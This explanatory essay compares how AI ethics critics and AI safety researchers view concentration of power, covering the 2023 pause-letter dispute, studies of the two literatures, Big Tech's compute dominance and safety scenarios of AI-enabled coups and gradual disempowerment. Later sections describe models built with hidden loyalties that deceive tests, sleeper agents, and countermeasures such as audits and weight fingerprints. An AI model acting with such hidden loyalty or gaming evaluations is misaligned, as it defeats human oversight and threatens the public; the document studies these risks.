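# Concentration of power as common ground between AI ethics and AI safety

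## The two groups and what they mean by concentrated power

In debates about artificial intelligence, concentration of power means that economic, political or coercive power shifts to a few people or organisations, and everyone else has fewer ways to check them. Two groups worry about this from different starting points. Big Tech critics, many of them from the field of AI ethics, study how AI systems and the firms behind them harm people and gain power over them now. AI safety researchers work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it and a small group using it to seize power. Since at least 2023, the two groups have argued in public about which harms matter most.

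Both labels are rough, and people under the same label often disagree. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the terms "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" only "for the sake of convenience". It sometimes treats alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what the people directing it intend, as a third camp.

### Where each group started

The critics began by asking whom automated systems hurt and who is accountable for the harm. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the US Congress in 2019 that facial recognition worked best on white men and worst on women of colour. That year, VentureBeat likened power to gravity because it affects every question in AI ethics, and reported the AI Now Institute's complaint that a few companies controlled the industry. Timnit Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), after Google dismissed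 her from its ethics team. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research*, she designed it to counter Big Tech's influence on AI research. The field's main conferences are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society.

Safety researchers began instead by asking how people could keep control of a machine more capable than themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated this concern as engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Safety researchers now work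 at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR and at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The two groups also have different funders. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc estimates that outside funders gave AI safety research $110 to 130 million in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy. Universities, government agencies and progressive foundations have funded most ethics work through smaller grants, though ten foundations announced a joint $500 million programme in October 2025.

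### The quarrel of 2023

The public break came with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its eventual 31,810 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The pause was meant to allow time for shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders. The signatories also said that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

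The letter's list of supporting research included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

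PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the reply at greater length. The four authors listed the dangers they considered immediate: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people". They denied that the public's role was to "adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals". The letter and the reply make much the same complaint about who makes the decisions about AI. But the signatories mostly feared what the machines might become, while the four authors blamed the companies and wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour.

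Distrust of the letter's sponsors made the disagreement worse. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's framing benefited the institute's supporters. The four authors also called the institute "longtermist", after the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a more economic objection in that institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were about to dominate the US market and that the letter missed this.

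A one-sentence statement in May listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked the statement as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*.

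Even in those months, some people shared the concerns of both groups. In June 2023 Gebru and Buolamwini signed a statement on AI harms and policy on FAccT's website, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT, and David Manheim, who writes on catastrophic risk. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future risks needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

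### How separate the two literatures are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 safety and ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with keywords from both counted as mixed. The researchers classified authors by the same rule. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

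They report that 83.1% of collaborations in this network stay within one side, and comparisons with randomised networks make chance an unlikely explanation. Other work has since used the figure, and *Closing the Gap* relies on it heavily. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the same study, or 51%, are mixed, which suggests less separation between the two sides.

The study gives separate rates of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These combine to exactly the overall 83.1% if every collaboration counted is between two people who are each labelled either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to a side, so the 83.1% figure doesn't show that few people work on both subjects. The mixed label is broad, though, since an author with nine safety papers and one stray ethics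 keyword would receive it.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero, but 81.8% still ran through the top 5%, so other people kept the communities connected. *Closing the Gap* overstates this result when it says that the connection "drops to zero" without the top 1%.

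Distances in the co-authorship network differ less than the word "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since researchers read and argue with much work by people they never write with.

### Four ways of handling the divide

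How researchers respond to the other field is a separate question from whether they write papers with its members. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four responses. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on two scales: how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. Confrontation scores high only on the first scale, coexistence only on the second, bridging on both and disengagement on neither.

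| Response | What people do | Possible benefit | Possible cost | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions and the influence of funders | Personal attacks and entrenched positions | 32 |
| Disengagement | Decline to discuss the tension | Researchers get on with concrete work | Caricatures go unchallenged | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Broad coalitions and a united front towards regulators | Problems between the fields go unstudied | 72 |
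| Critical bridging | Map disagreements and work together where they can | Shared definitions and jointly designed tests | False consensus over real differences of value | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the term as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper falls into the category by scoring low on both scales, so the figure sounds worse than it is. A study of how image classifiers cope with noisy data, for example, will usually score low on both without any deliberate refusal. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

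The small remainder differed by field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers more often coexisted with the other field or bridged the two. A model made these classifications, and the numbers of papers are small. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves and reached substantial agreement with the model, but only after revising some of their scores in light of its reasons.

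They favour a limited form of critical bridging, in which researchers would share problems, such as how to test whether a safety evaluation measures anything, without having to merge their communities or settle their philosophical differences. They still see a place for confrontation and disengagement, because some disagreements are real and a forced synthesis would hide them.

### Three senses of concentrated power

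Part of the difficulty is that "power" means at least three things in this debate. An invented company, Larkfield, can illustrate all of them. Larkfield trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It owns a lot of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run them. It keeps its models' trained parameters private, while a rival might release its own as open weights, which others can download, run and modify.

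Suppose first that Larkfield sells 70% of the AI services that hospitals and banks buy. It raises its prices by a third, and they pay because switching would cost more. To assess this market power, economists would look first at market concentration, the share that the largest firms hold, and then at how easily customers could leave. Larkfield still answers to courts and competition authorities. If it agreed with its rivals on pacing, a deliberate slowdown of frontier development across companies or countries, the competition authorities might ask whether the firms had formed a cartel.

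If Larkfield spends its profits on election campaigns and lends its lawyers to the ministry that writes the AI rules, the likely result is regulatory capture, in which companies control or strongly influence the rules meant to restrain them. If civil servants also draft policy with Larkfield's models and much of the public gets its news from its chatbot, the company gains influence over government and public life. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, and that each kind of power then reinforces the other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, takes up his argument.

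People in both groups worry about this kind of influence. Myers West, in the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, describes tech companies gaining powers "that go way beyond just deepening their pockets". On the safety side, an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, opens with a scenario in which there is no coup, elections continue and voters grow richer, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

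But Larkfield's influence still depends on other people. Officials have to carry out the policy, and soldiers and police have to obey. If enough of them refuse, even the most influential company in the country can't impose its policy. Suppose that Larkfield's AI agents run the army, the police and the tax office, and answer only to its two founders. A strike or a mutiny would no longer stop the founders, because the people who might strike or mutiny would no longer do the work. Safety researchers have written at length about this ability to rule without anyone else's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists as its first danger that leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems "singularly loyal to them".

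If the founders used those agents to take over the state without legitimate consent, that would be a power grab. If most people then lost the ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives, that would be disempowerment. Alignment in the narrow sense would not help, since Larkfield's agents would be doing what the people directing them intended.

An actor can have one of these kinds of power without the others. Larkfield might lose most of its customers to cheaper rivals but keep its crucial military contract. A president could acquire a loyal automated army without owning any company, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a "self-coup" by people already in office among the possible military power grabs. Breaking Larkfield into three firms would deal with its prices but might not reduce its influence over the ministry.

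Definitions often blur these distinctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the risk as AI-driven concentration of "power and resources" that leads to inequality and an unfair distribution of benefits. An expert worried about Larkfield's prices and an expert worried about its army could both say this definition describes their concern.

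One kind of power also does not automatically lead to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Someone who predicts a dictatorship from Larkfield's 70% market share would have to explain, among other things, why no court would stop the company and how its agents would come to command the army.

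## The case made by critics of Big Tech

Critics of Big Tech argue that a few companies already have too much power, that AI is adding to it, and that this is harming other people now. Their case does not depend on a future coup. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Meredith Whittaker co-founded, has set out this view at length. *Artificial Power*, its report on the state of the industry (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), repeats a claim from the institute's 2023 report that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

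Critics of Big Tech argue that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon gain power because almost everyone who builds AI needs something these companies own. The critics also argue that AI gives employers, landlords and government agencies more power, because they can use it to make decisions about people who have no way to refuse.

### How large models favour large companies

By 2012 the big technology companies had spent years collecting data, building data centres and buying rivals. They also controlled the search engines, phones and office software through which new products reach customers. That year AlexNet, a program running on just two graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm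 in AI* (2024) quotes this remark in its account of how the field came to favour scale.

According to *AI and Compute*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the compute that top models needed doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. The power of an individual chip had tended to double only every two years. Most of the growth therefore had to come from using more chips, which Google could afford far more easily than a university could.

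Whittaker (2021) argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute, not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to study the resulting AI systems depended on the companies that owned the data and compute, which gave those companies influence over what the public learns about AI. Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, produced twice as much of the research at major AI conferences as any other company or university. Companies were also sponsoring individual PhD students and sharing professors with universities.

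How much of this was capture is debatable. Brennan and colleagues call the pursuit of scale "a choice" that locked in the companies' control. But the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods using more computation outperform others in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If he is right, researchers without any corporate money would also have scaled up their models, as AlexNet's creators had begun to do with two chips. Corporate funding would then explain less about why models grew than about which criticisms of them went unstudied. Either way, developers' need for compute is the same.

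That need makes AI developers dependent on large cloud companies. OpenAI got computing power from Microsoft at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a share of its future revenue. By mid-2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, that share was 20%, and OpenAI was paying more than $1 billion a year for Microsoft's services. Anthropic had arrangements with Google and Amazon, and the French developer Mistral had one with Microsoft. Even companies that set out to compete with the cloud giants can end up relying on them. When CoreWeave, a newer cloud provider, prepared to go public, its financial documents showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on business from companies like Microsoft.

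Businesses that never train a model are dependent in the same way. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells technology to governments, partners with Google's cloud division. Brennan and colleagues expect a company like Deloitte to add Google's Gemini model to its government contracts because that is easiest, even if another model would be better. This is a forecast, but office software has spread in much the same way.

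Big Tech companies then spend this money on expansion. They spent more than $180 billion on data centres and infrastructure in 2024, and four of them expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. The public pays part of the cost. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while ordinary residents pay 7%. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would spend $492.6 million a year on power, so the exemption would cost the state about $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. A Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites told the *New York Times* they could not think of a decision that tax incentives had settled. If that is typical, states are giving up this revenue for very little in return.

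Companies also spend on politics. In January 2025, Virginia lawmakers from both parties proposed several bills on data centres, on issues such as transparency and who pays for new power lines and plants. A political action committee connected to the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, gave state lawmakers over $100,000. Only one bill passed, and the governor vetoed it, though it would only have allowed studies of the effects on water and farmland. The donations may not have decided the outcome, since bills fail for many reasons. But the companies had the money and motive to fight every bill, while few households would do the same over somewhat higher electricity costs.

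One objection is that models might stop needing so much compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. Brennan and colleagues reply that leading models still need enormous resources, and that people will use more AI as it gets cheaper. They add that cheap models favour companies with existing customers, such as Meta and Apple, whose shares rose on the day Nvidia's fell by nearly 17%.

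These are reasonable points, but together they imply that Big Tech wins whether compute stays scarce or becomes cheap, so news about efficiency can't test that claim. A better test is whether a developer can become independent of its host, and by 2025 OpenAI had partly done so. It no longer had to use Microsoft exclusively, and Brennan and colleagues themselves describe the relationship as moving towards "mutual dependence". If developers gain the upper hand, a few companies will still hold the power, but not all of them will have held it in 2012.

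### AI used on people who cannot refuse

Brennan and colleagues write that "AI is predominantly used on us, not by us." Most people think of AI as something like ChatGPT, which they can close. They have much less choice about the software that screens their job application, sets their rent or checks their claim for benefits. The institution using the software knows what data went in and what score came out, but the person affected may learn only the result, and often doesn't know that software was involved.

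Senator Edward Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* describes a 63-year-old delivery driver who learned from an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his job, after an algorithm had judged his performance. When he tried to appeal, he got more automated emails. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a No Robot Bosses Act to stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for decisions about workers.

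The same arrangement caused harm on a larger scale in Michigan. More than a decade ago, the state spent $47 million on an automated system to detect benefit fraud. It used the system to accuse more than 60,000 residents, and 70% of the determinations were wrong. If each determination concerned one person, Michigan wrongly accused at least 42,000 people.

The people Michigan accused of fraud couldn't take their claims to a rival office, whereas a shop that accused most of its honest customers of theft would soon lose them. An official who suspects fraud would normally have to put together a case against one person. Automation let the state make tens of thousands of accusations with little extra work, while each resident still had to prepare a defence. Brennan and colleagues say that the errors in this and similar cases came to light because people worked out that a system had wronged them,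 then used the courts and public pressure to force a correction. Someone who doesn't know why a landlord turned them down can't begin that process. An investigation by *The Markup* and the *New York Times* into hundreds of lawsuits over tenant-screening software found applicants in that position.

Brennan and colleagues write that AI is "consistently deployed" in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. Their evidence is a long list of failures, including a Dutch system that led to false findings of child-benefit fraud against tens of thousands of people. This list can show that the harm is serious and recurs, but it can't show how often AI systems cause harm, because nobody has counted the systems that worked without complaint. The count of failures is also incomplete, since many victims never find out. Both gaps would shrink if agencies had to publish which systems they use and how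 often people successfully appeal.

Another difficulty is that Michigan could have gained its power over claimants without Big Tech, using software from a tiny supplier. Similarly, if a hospital schedules nurses with a model from the invented company Larkfield, the hospital gains power over the nurses and Larkfield gains a customer. Brennan and colleagues anticipate this objection, comparing it to the complaint that a small business doesn't prop up the electricity monopoly just by switching on the lights. They answer that small suppliers are locked into the cloud companies, which can push their own models through those suppliers. Sagitec, which sells software for running government benefits, uses Microsoft's cloud, for instance.

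This shows that cloud companies profit from such systems, but it doesn't show that they control how a benefits office uses them. The two parts of the argument therefore call for different remedies. A right of appeal could help a wrongly accused claimant without changing Microsoft's cloud business, and breaking up Microsoft would not create that right.

### Why the critics say accuracy is not enough

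Brennan and colleagues argue that the harm occurs "whether or not the technology even works well". Michigan is an example of technology that worked badly. Their example of technology that did what its buyer wanted is the tracking system in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon tracks workers by the minute and can fire someone for thirty minutes of "time off task" on three separate days within a year. That time includes going to the toilet and helping a colleague lift a heavy package. More accurate tracking would only make Amazon's productivity quotas stricter, and in late 2024 a Senate investigation linked those quotas to injury rates almost twice the industry's.

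In other cases, a more accurate model would not help the people it assesses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants, used a risk score to help decide whom to hold. At several points, ICE set the tool so that it would not recommend release for anyone, which led to a 2020 lawsuit over the constitutional right to due process.

AI can shift power even when no one uses it. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cited AI's promise as it cut jobs and gained access to data across federal agencies. Brennan and colleagues say that whether the team used AI for these tasks "is beside the point", because the talk of AI had already helped it get the data.

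The critics are right that accuracy doesn't determine who holds power, but it matters a great deal to the people affected. An accurate system in Michigan would have spared tens of thousands of residents a false accusation, and finding real fraud is a legitimate aim. A fraud detection system differs from a detention tool that never recommends release both in its purpose and in whether people can see and challenge its decisions.

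### What later events have overtaken

*Artificial Power* also makes claims about how little AI could do and how little money it made, some of which now look badly dated. In 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only compress and remix what people have already made. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

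Everyday work has also changed. Brennan and colleagues described programmers whose employers pressed them to produce more code with AI, at the expense of their skills. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share later undone did not rise. The tools were clearly useful, but the employer still decided how much developers had to produce.

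The claims about profit have held up better, or at least nobody has refuted them as clearly. Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon. Companies that supply the AI boom are making money. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But Nvidia's income is other companies' spending, so it doesn't show whether the developers and cloud companies will earn that spending back. We don't yet know whether the report is right that a bubble will burst.

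The argument about power barely depends on either claim. Microsoft, Google and Meta had profitable businesses before the AI boom and could pay for data centres with those profits. More capable models also give customers a stronger reason to depend on the companies that supply them, and give employers more ways to monitor and direct their staff.

Progress in AI does more damage to the hopeful side of the case. Brennan and colleagues described the industry's power as "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", which suggested that campaigners faced a weaker opponent than it seemed. That is harder to believe of companies whose products solve famous problems. Rejecting large-scale AI, as Brennan and colleagues recommend, also means giving up more when it has more to offer. They answered part of this objection by accepting that AI helps cancer research but denying that this requires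 the unlimited growth of giant companies. They could point out that the most successful medical tools did not use large language models, but they can't say the same of a proof from OpenAI, one of the largest developers.

### AI Now's position in late 2026

AI Now's campaigns in 2026 have focused on who may restrain the industry. In June it signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), an open letter against a draft federal law that would have overridden many state laws on AI. A copy from Check My Ads, an online advertising watchdog, lists AI Now among the signatories. They welcomed some of the draft, including its money for workforce training, but told Congress that it could pass those parts on their own merits. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could build on.

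In November, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute. The data company Palantir, which built the database that ICE uses to choose whom to arrest in raids, hired a former Democratic senator as it faced scrutiny in the new Congress. Commenting on Palantir, Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, warned that technology companies would go to great lengths to improve their reputations and avoid accountability.

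In November 2026, the AI Now Institute's main target was a bill to speed up permits for energy and other projects. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (13 November 2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute objects that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over Big Tech, and would greatly expand data centres in exchange for "token" protection for electricity customers.

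The bill's sponsors, two Republicans and two Democrats, instead say that it will modernise the grid, lower bills and speed up clean energy, according to Maloney's critical newsletter article *The AI Land Grab Behind America’s “Affordability” Bill* (2026). The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. A House vote was still to come on 24 November, according to the *Jayapal Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), in which Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, called herself "a strong NO". Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, also used the word "bailout" and tied the bill to a White House plan to protect AI from economic reality.

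"Bailout" is the weakest part of this criticism. The word implies that the industry would fail without help, which relies on the unproven claim of a bubble. A faster permit is also not a payment. The objection about local powers would hold even if every AI company were highly profitable.

Those powers had just proved effective. On 3 November, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost almost all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). AI Now cited the elections as proof that voters had rejected the AI build-out. Forty-one local votes can't represent the whole country, but they show that communities can still refuse data centres when the law lets them.

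## The case made by AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers start from a limit on power that even dictators have faced, whereas critics of Big Tech start from the power that companies and government agencies already have. Dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Forethought, in its work on coups, calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power". AI would remove this check if it did all of these people's jobs.

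Large projects face the same limit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone who attempts something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. The check has never been perfect, though. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, so they had no chance to object.

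A hypothetical country of 10 million people can show what automation would change. Its army, police and ministries employ 200,000 people, and the state stops working if more than a quarter of them refuse orders. The president has lost an election but wants to stay in office, and he has 20,000 supporters who will do whatever he asks. Later, AI takes over 99% of the government's jobs.

| | Before automation | After automation |
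|---|---|---|
| People who run the army, police and ministries | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| How many of them must cooperate | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| The president's devoted supporters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Other people he needs | At least 130,000 | None |

Before automation, the president could give all 20,000 of his devoted supporters a government job and still need 130,000 other people to go along with him. After automation, he can fill all 2,000 posts with devoted supporters and have 18,000 to spare, so nobody who might refuse has a job that matters. This makes him harder to stop, even though it would now take just over 500 refusals instead of just over 50,000.

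The president may not need to automate the whole state. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from stepping in. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A few battalions of obedient machines would lack that loyalty unless someone had built it into them.

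### How a small group could seize power quickly

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that such AI would be far more capable than existing systems but was plausible within five or ten years.

A leader might get machines that are openly loyal to him without appearing to plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the army, so he has a respectable reason to ask that its robots obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and some of the robots then carry out illegal orders.

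The risk that military AI could be used in a coup is hard to remove. Military AI today follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent a coup, a robot soldier would sometimes have to refuse an order that the president insists is legal. Generals may not want a machine to make that judgement, and in a constitutional crisis even the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law is. Whoever trains the robots to settle such questions also gains some power over the outcome.

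AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Forethought thinks this person would most likely be the head of an AI company. In this scenario, the chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI, then tells it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which does the same to its successors. Years later, the army buys weapons that one of these models designed. It tests them carefully, but the models have been working all along to pass such tests.

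Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These early examples were crude and easy to detect. Hiding a loyalty in a major company's model would also have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Forethought worries that those colleagues may no longer be there. It accepts that detection methods will improve too, so much depends on whether outside auditors have tools as good as the developer's.

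Even if no country automates its army, a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. Companies have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public and from most of their own staff. But a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a president on grounds of national security. Either could then use the AI to hack other people's machines or plan a political campaign. In another scenario, the government tries to break up a company that has automated its factories, and the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small attack drones.

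Other uses would take much less advanced AI. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI would let a leader enforce obscure laws against opponents and ignore the same offences by allies. This is easier to believe than the drone factory scenario, because Michigan's benefit-fraud system made tens of thousands of accusations with software that is now over a decade old.

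Safety researchers also fear that a regime of this kind might never end. 80,000 Hours recalls that the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. That regime lasted four years. Dictators eventually die, but AI could go on enforcing their wishes, and people whose work was no longer needed couldn't bring down the government by striking. If one country controlled the whole world, there would also be no foreign army to overthrow it.

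### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants some AI systems or people to remain able to refuse orders. Under its proposals, developers would train AI to follow the law and to reject any request to tamper with another model's loyalties. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect every weapon. Large groups of autonomous weapons would need approval from several officials, or would answer to many junior officers, each able to refuse.

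A more tentative proposal would ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave human soldiers to handle any domestic uprising. The president of the invented country would then have to persuade soldiers again.

Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams would handle different stages of training, so that nobody could tamper with the whole process alone. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and check later that nobody had altered it. The audits matter more, because a fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty built in before it was taken.

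Sharing access is harder because some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Forethought would share AI that is good at strategy widely, or at least with auditors and politicians from every party. AI that can hack would go first to people who protect important computer systems. Few people would get AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies would oversee how they used it. Forethought also warns against merging all frontier development into one government project unless other dangers make that necessary.

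A powerful leader could abolish these safeguards on the way to a coup, which is their obvious weakness. Forethought replies that a government can't unilaterally rewrite a contract with an AI company, and that many leaders would only consider seizing power if they had an easy chance. The second point is stronger. A contract restrains a president only if judges enforce it and officials obey them, and a would-be dictator would try to replace both. But safeguards that make a coup slow and visible could still deter someone who had never planned one.

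### How people could lose influence slowly

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a long series of small improvements in AI could be enough to cause this. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests mainly because they needed human participation. If machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

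In the economy, a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even employers who would rather keep their staff feel pressure to let them go. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to please them. Something similar could happen in culture, where AI competes with people as artists and even as companions. If machines wrote most of what people read, human tastes and arguments would have less influence on how culture developed. A government could replace its officials with AI and come to depend on AI companies for money, while citizens continued to vote.

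People would presumably notice power concentrating and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each remedy depends on something else that is weakening. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from automation would then spend some of those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would automate more and have even more to spend.

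80,000 Hours describes how AI could leave a few people in charge. In its hypothetical scenario, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. A company called Apex AI gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the country's AI compute, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens consult their own AI assistants, most of which come from the same two companies, and the president gives up after the assistants argue for the merger.

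A company could even outgrow the rest of the world economy. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Suppose one reached 1%, then doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would pass half of world output after seven years and 99% after fourteen. But it would have to keep its lead all that time, while its customers got richer from what it sold them and its rivals copied it. 80,000 Hours agrees that such complications make this outcome less likely.

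The slow route relies on fewer technical surprises than a coup, and businesses do face pressure to automate. The claim that nobody could reverse the process is much weaker. Competition can bankrupt a company within a year or two if it refuses to automate, but a country that protects human jobs doesn't collapse just because its neighbour grows faster. Partial automation would also leave many people with labour to withhold. If AI did a third of all work, a general strike by everyone else would still be a disaster for the government.

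### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a government funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. Economists and political scientists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to be badly governed the "resource curse". A government that relies on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive, so it has a selfish reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government that can get its money from oil has less reason to do so.

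Drago and Laine expect AI to resemble oil more than it resembles the steam engine. AI takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who earn money from it won't need ordinary people for revenue. Steam engines, by contrast, needed workers to run them.

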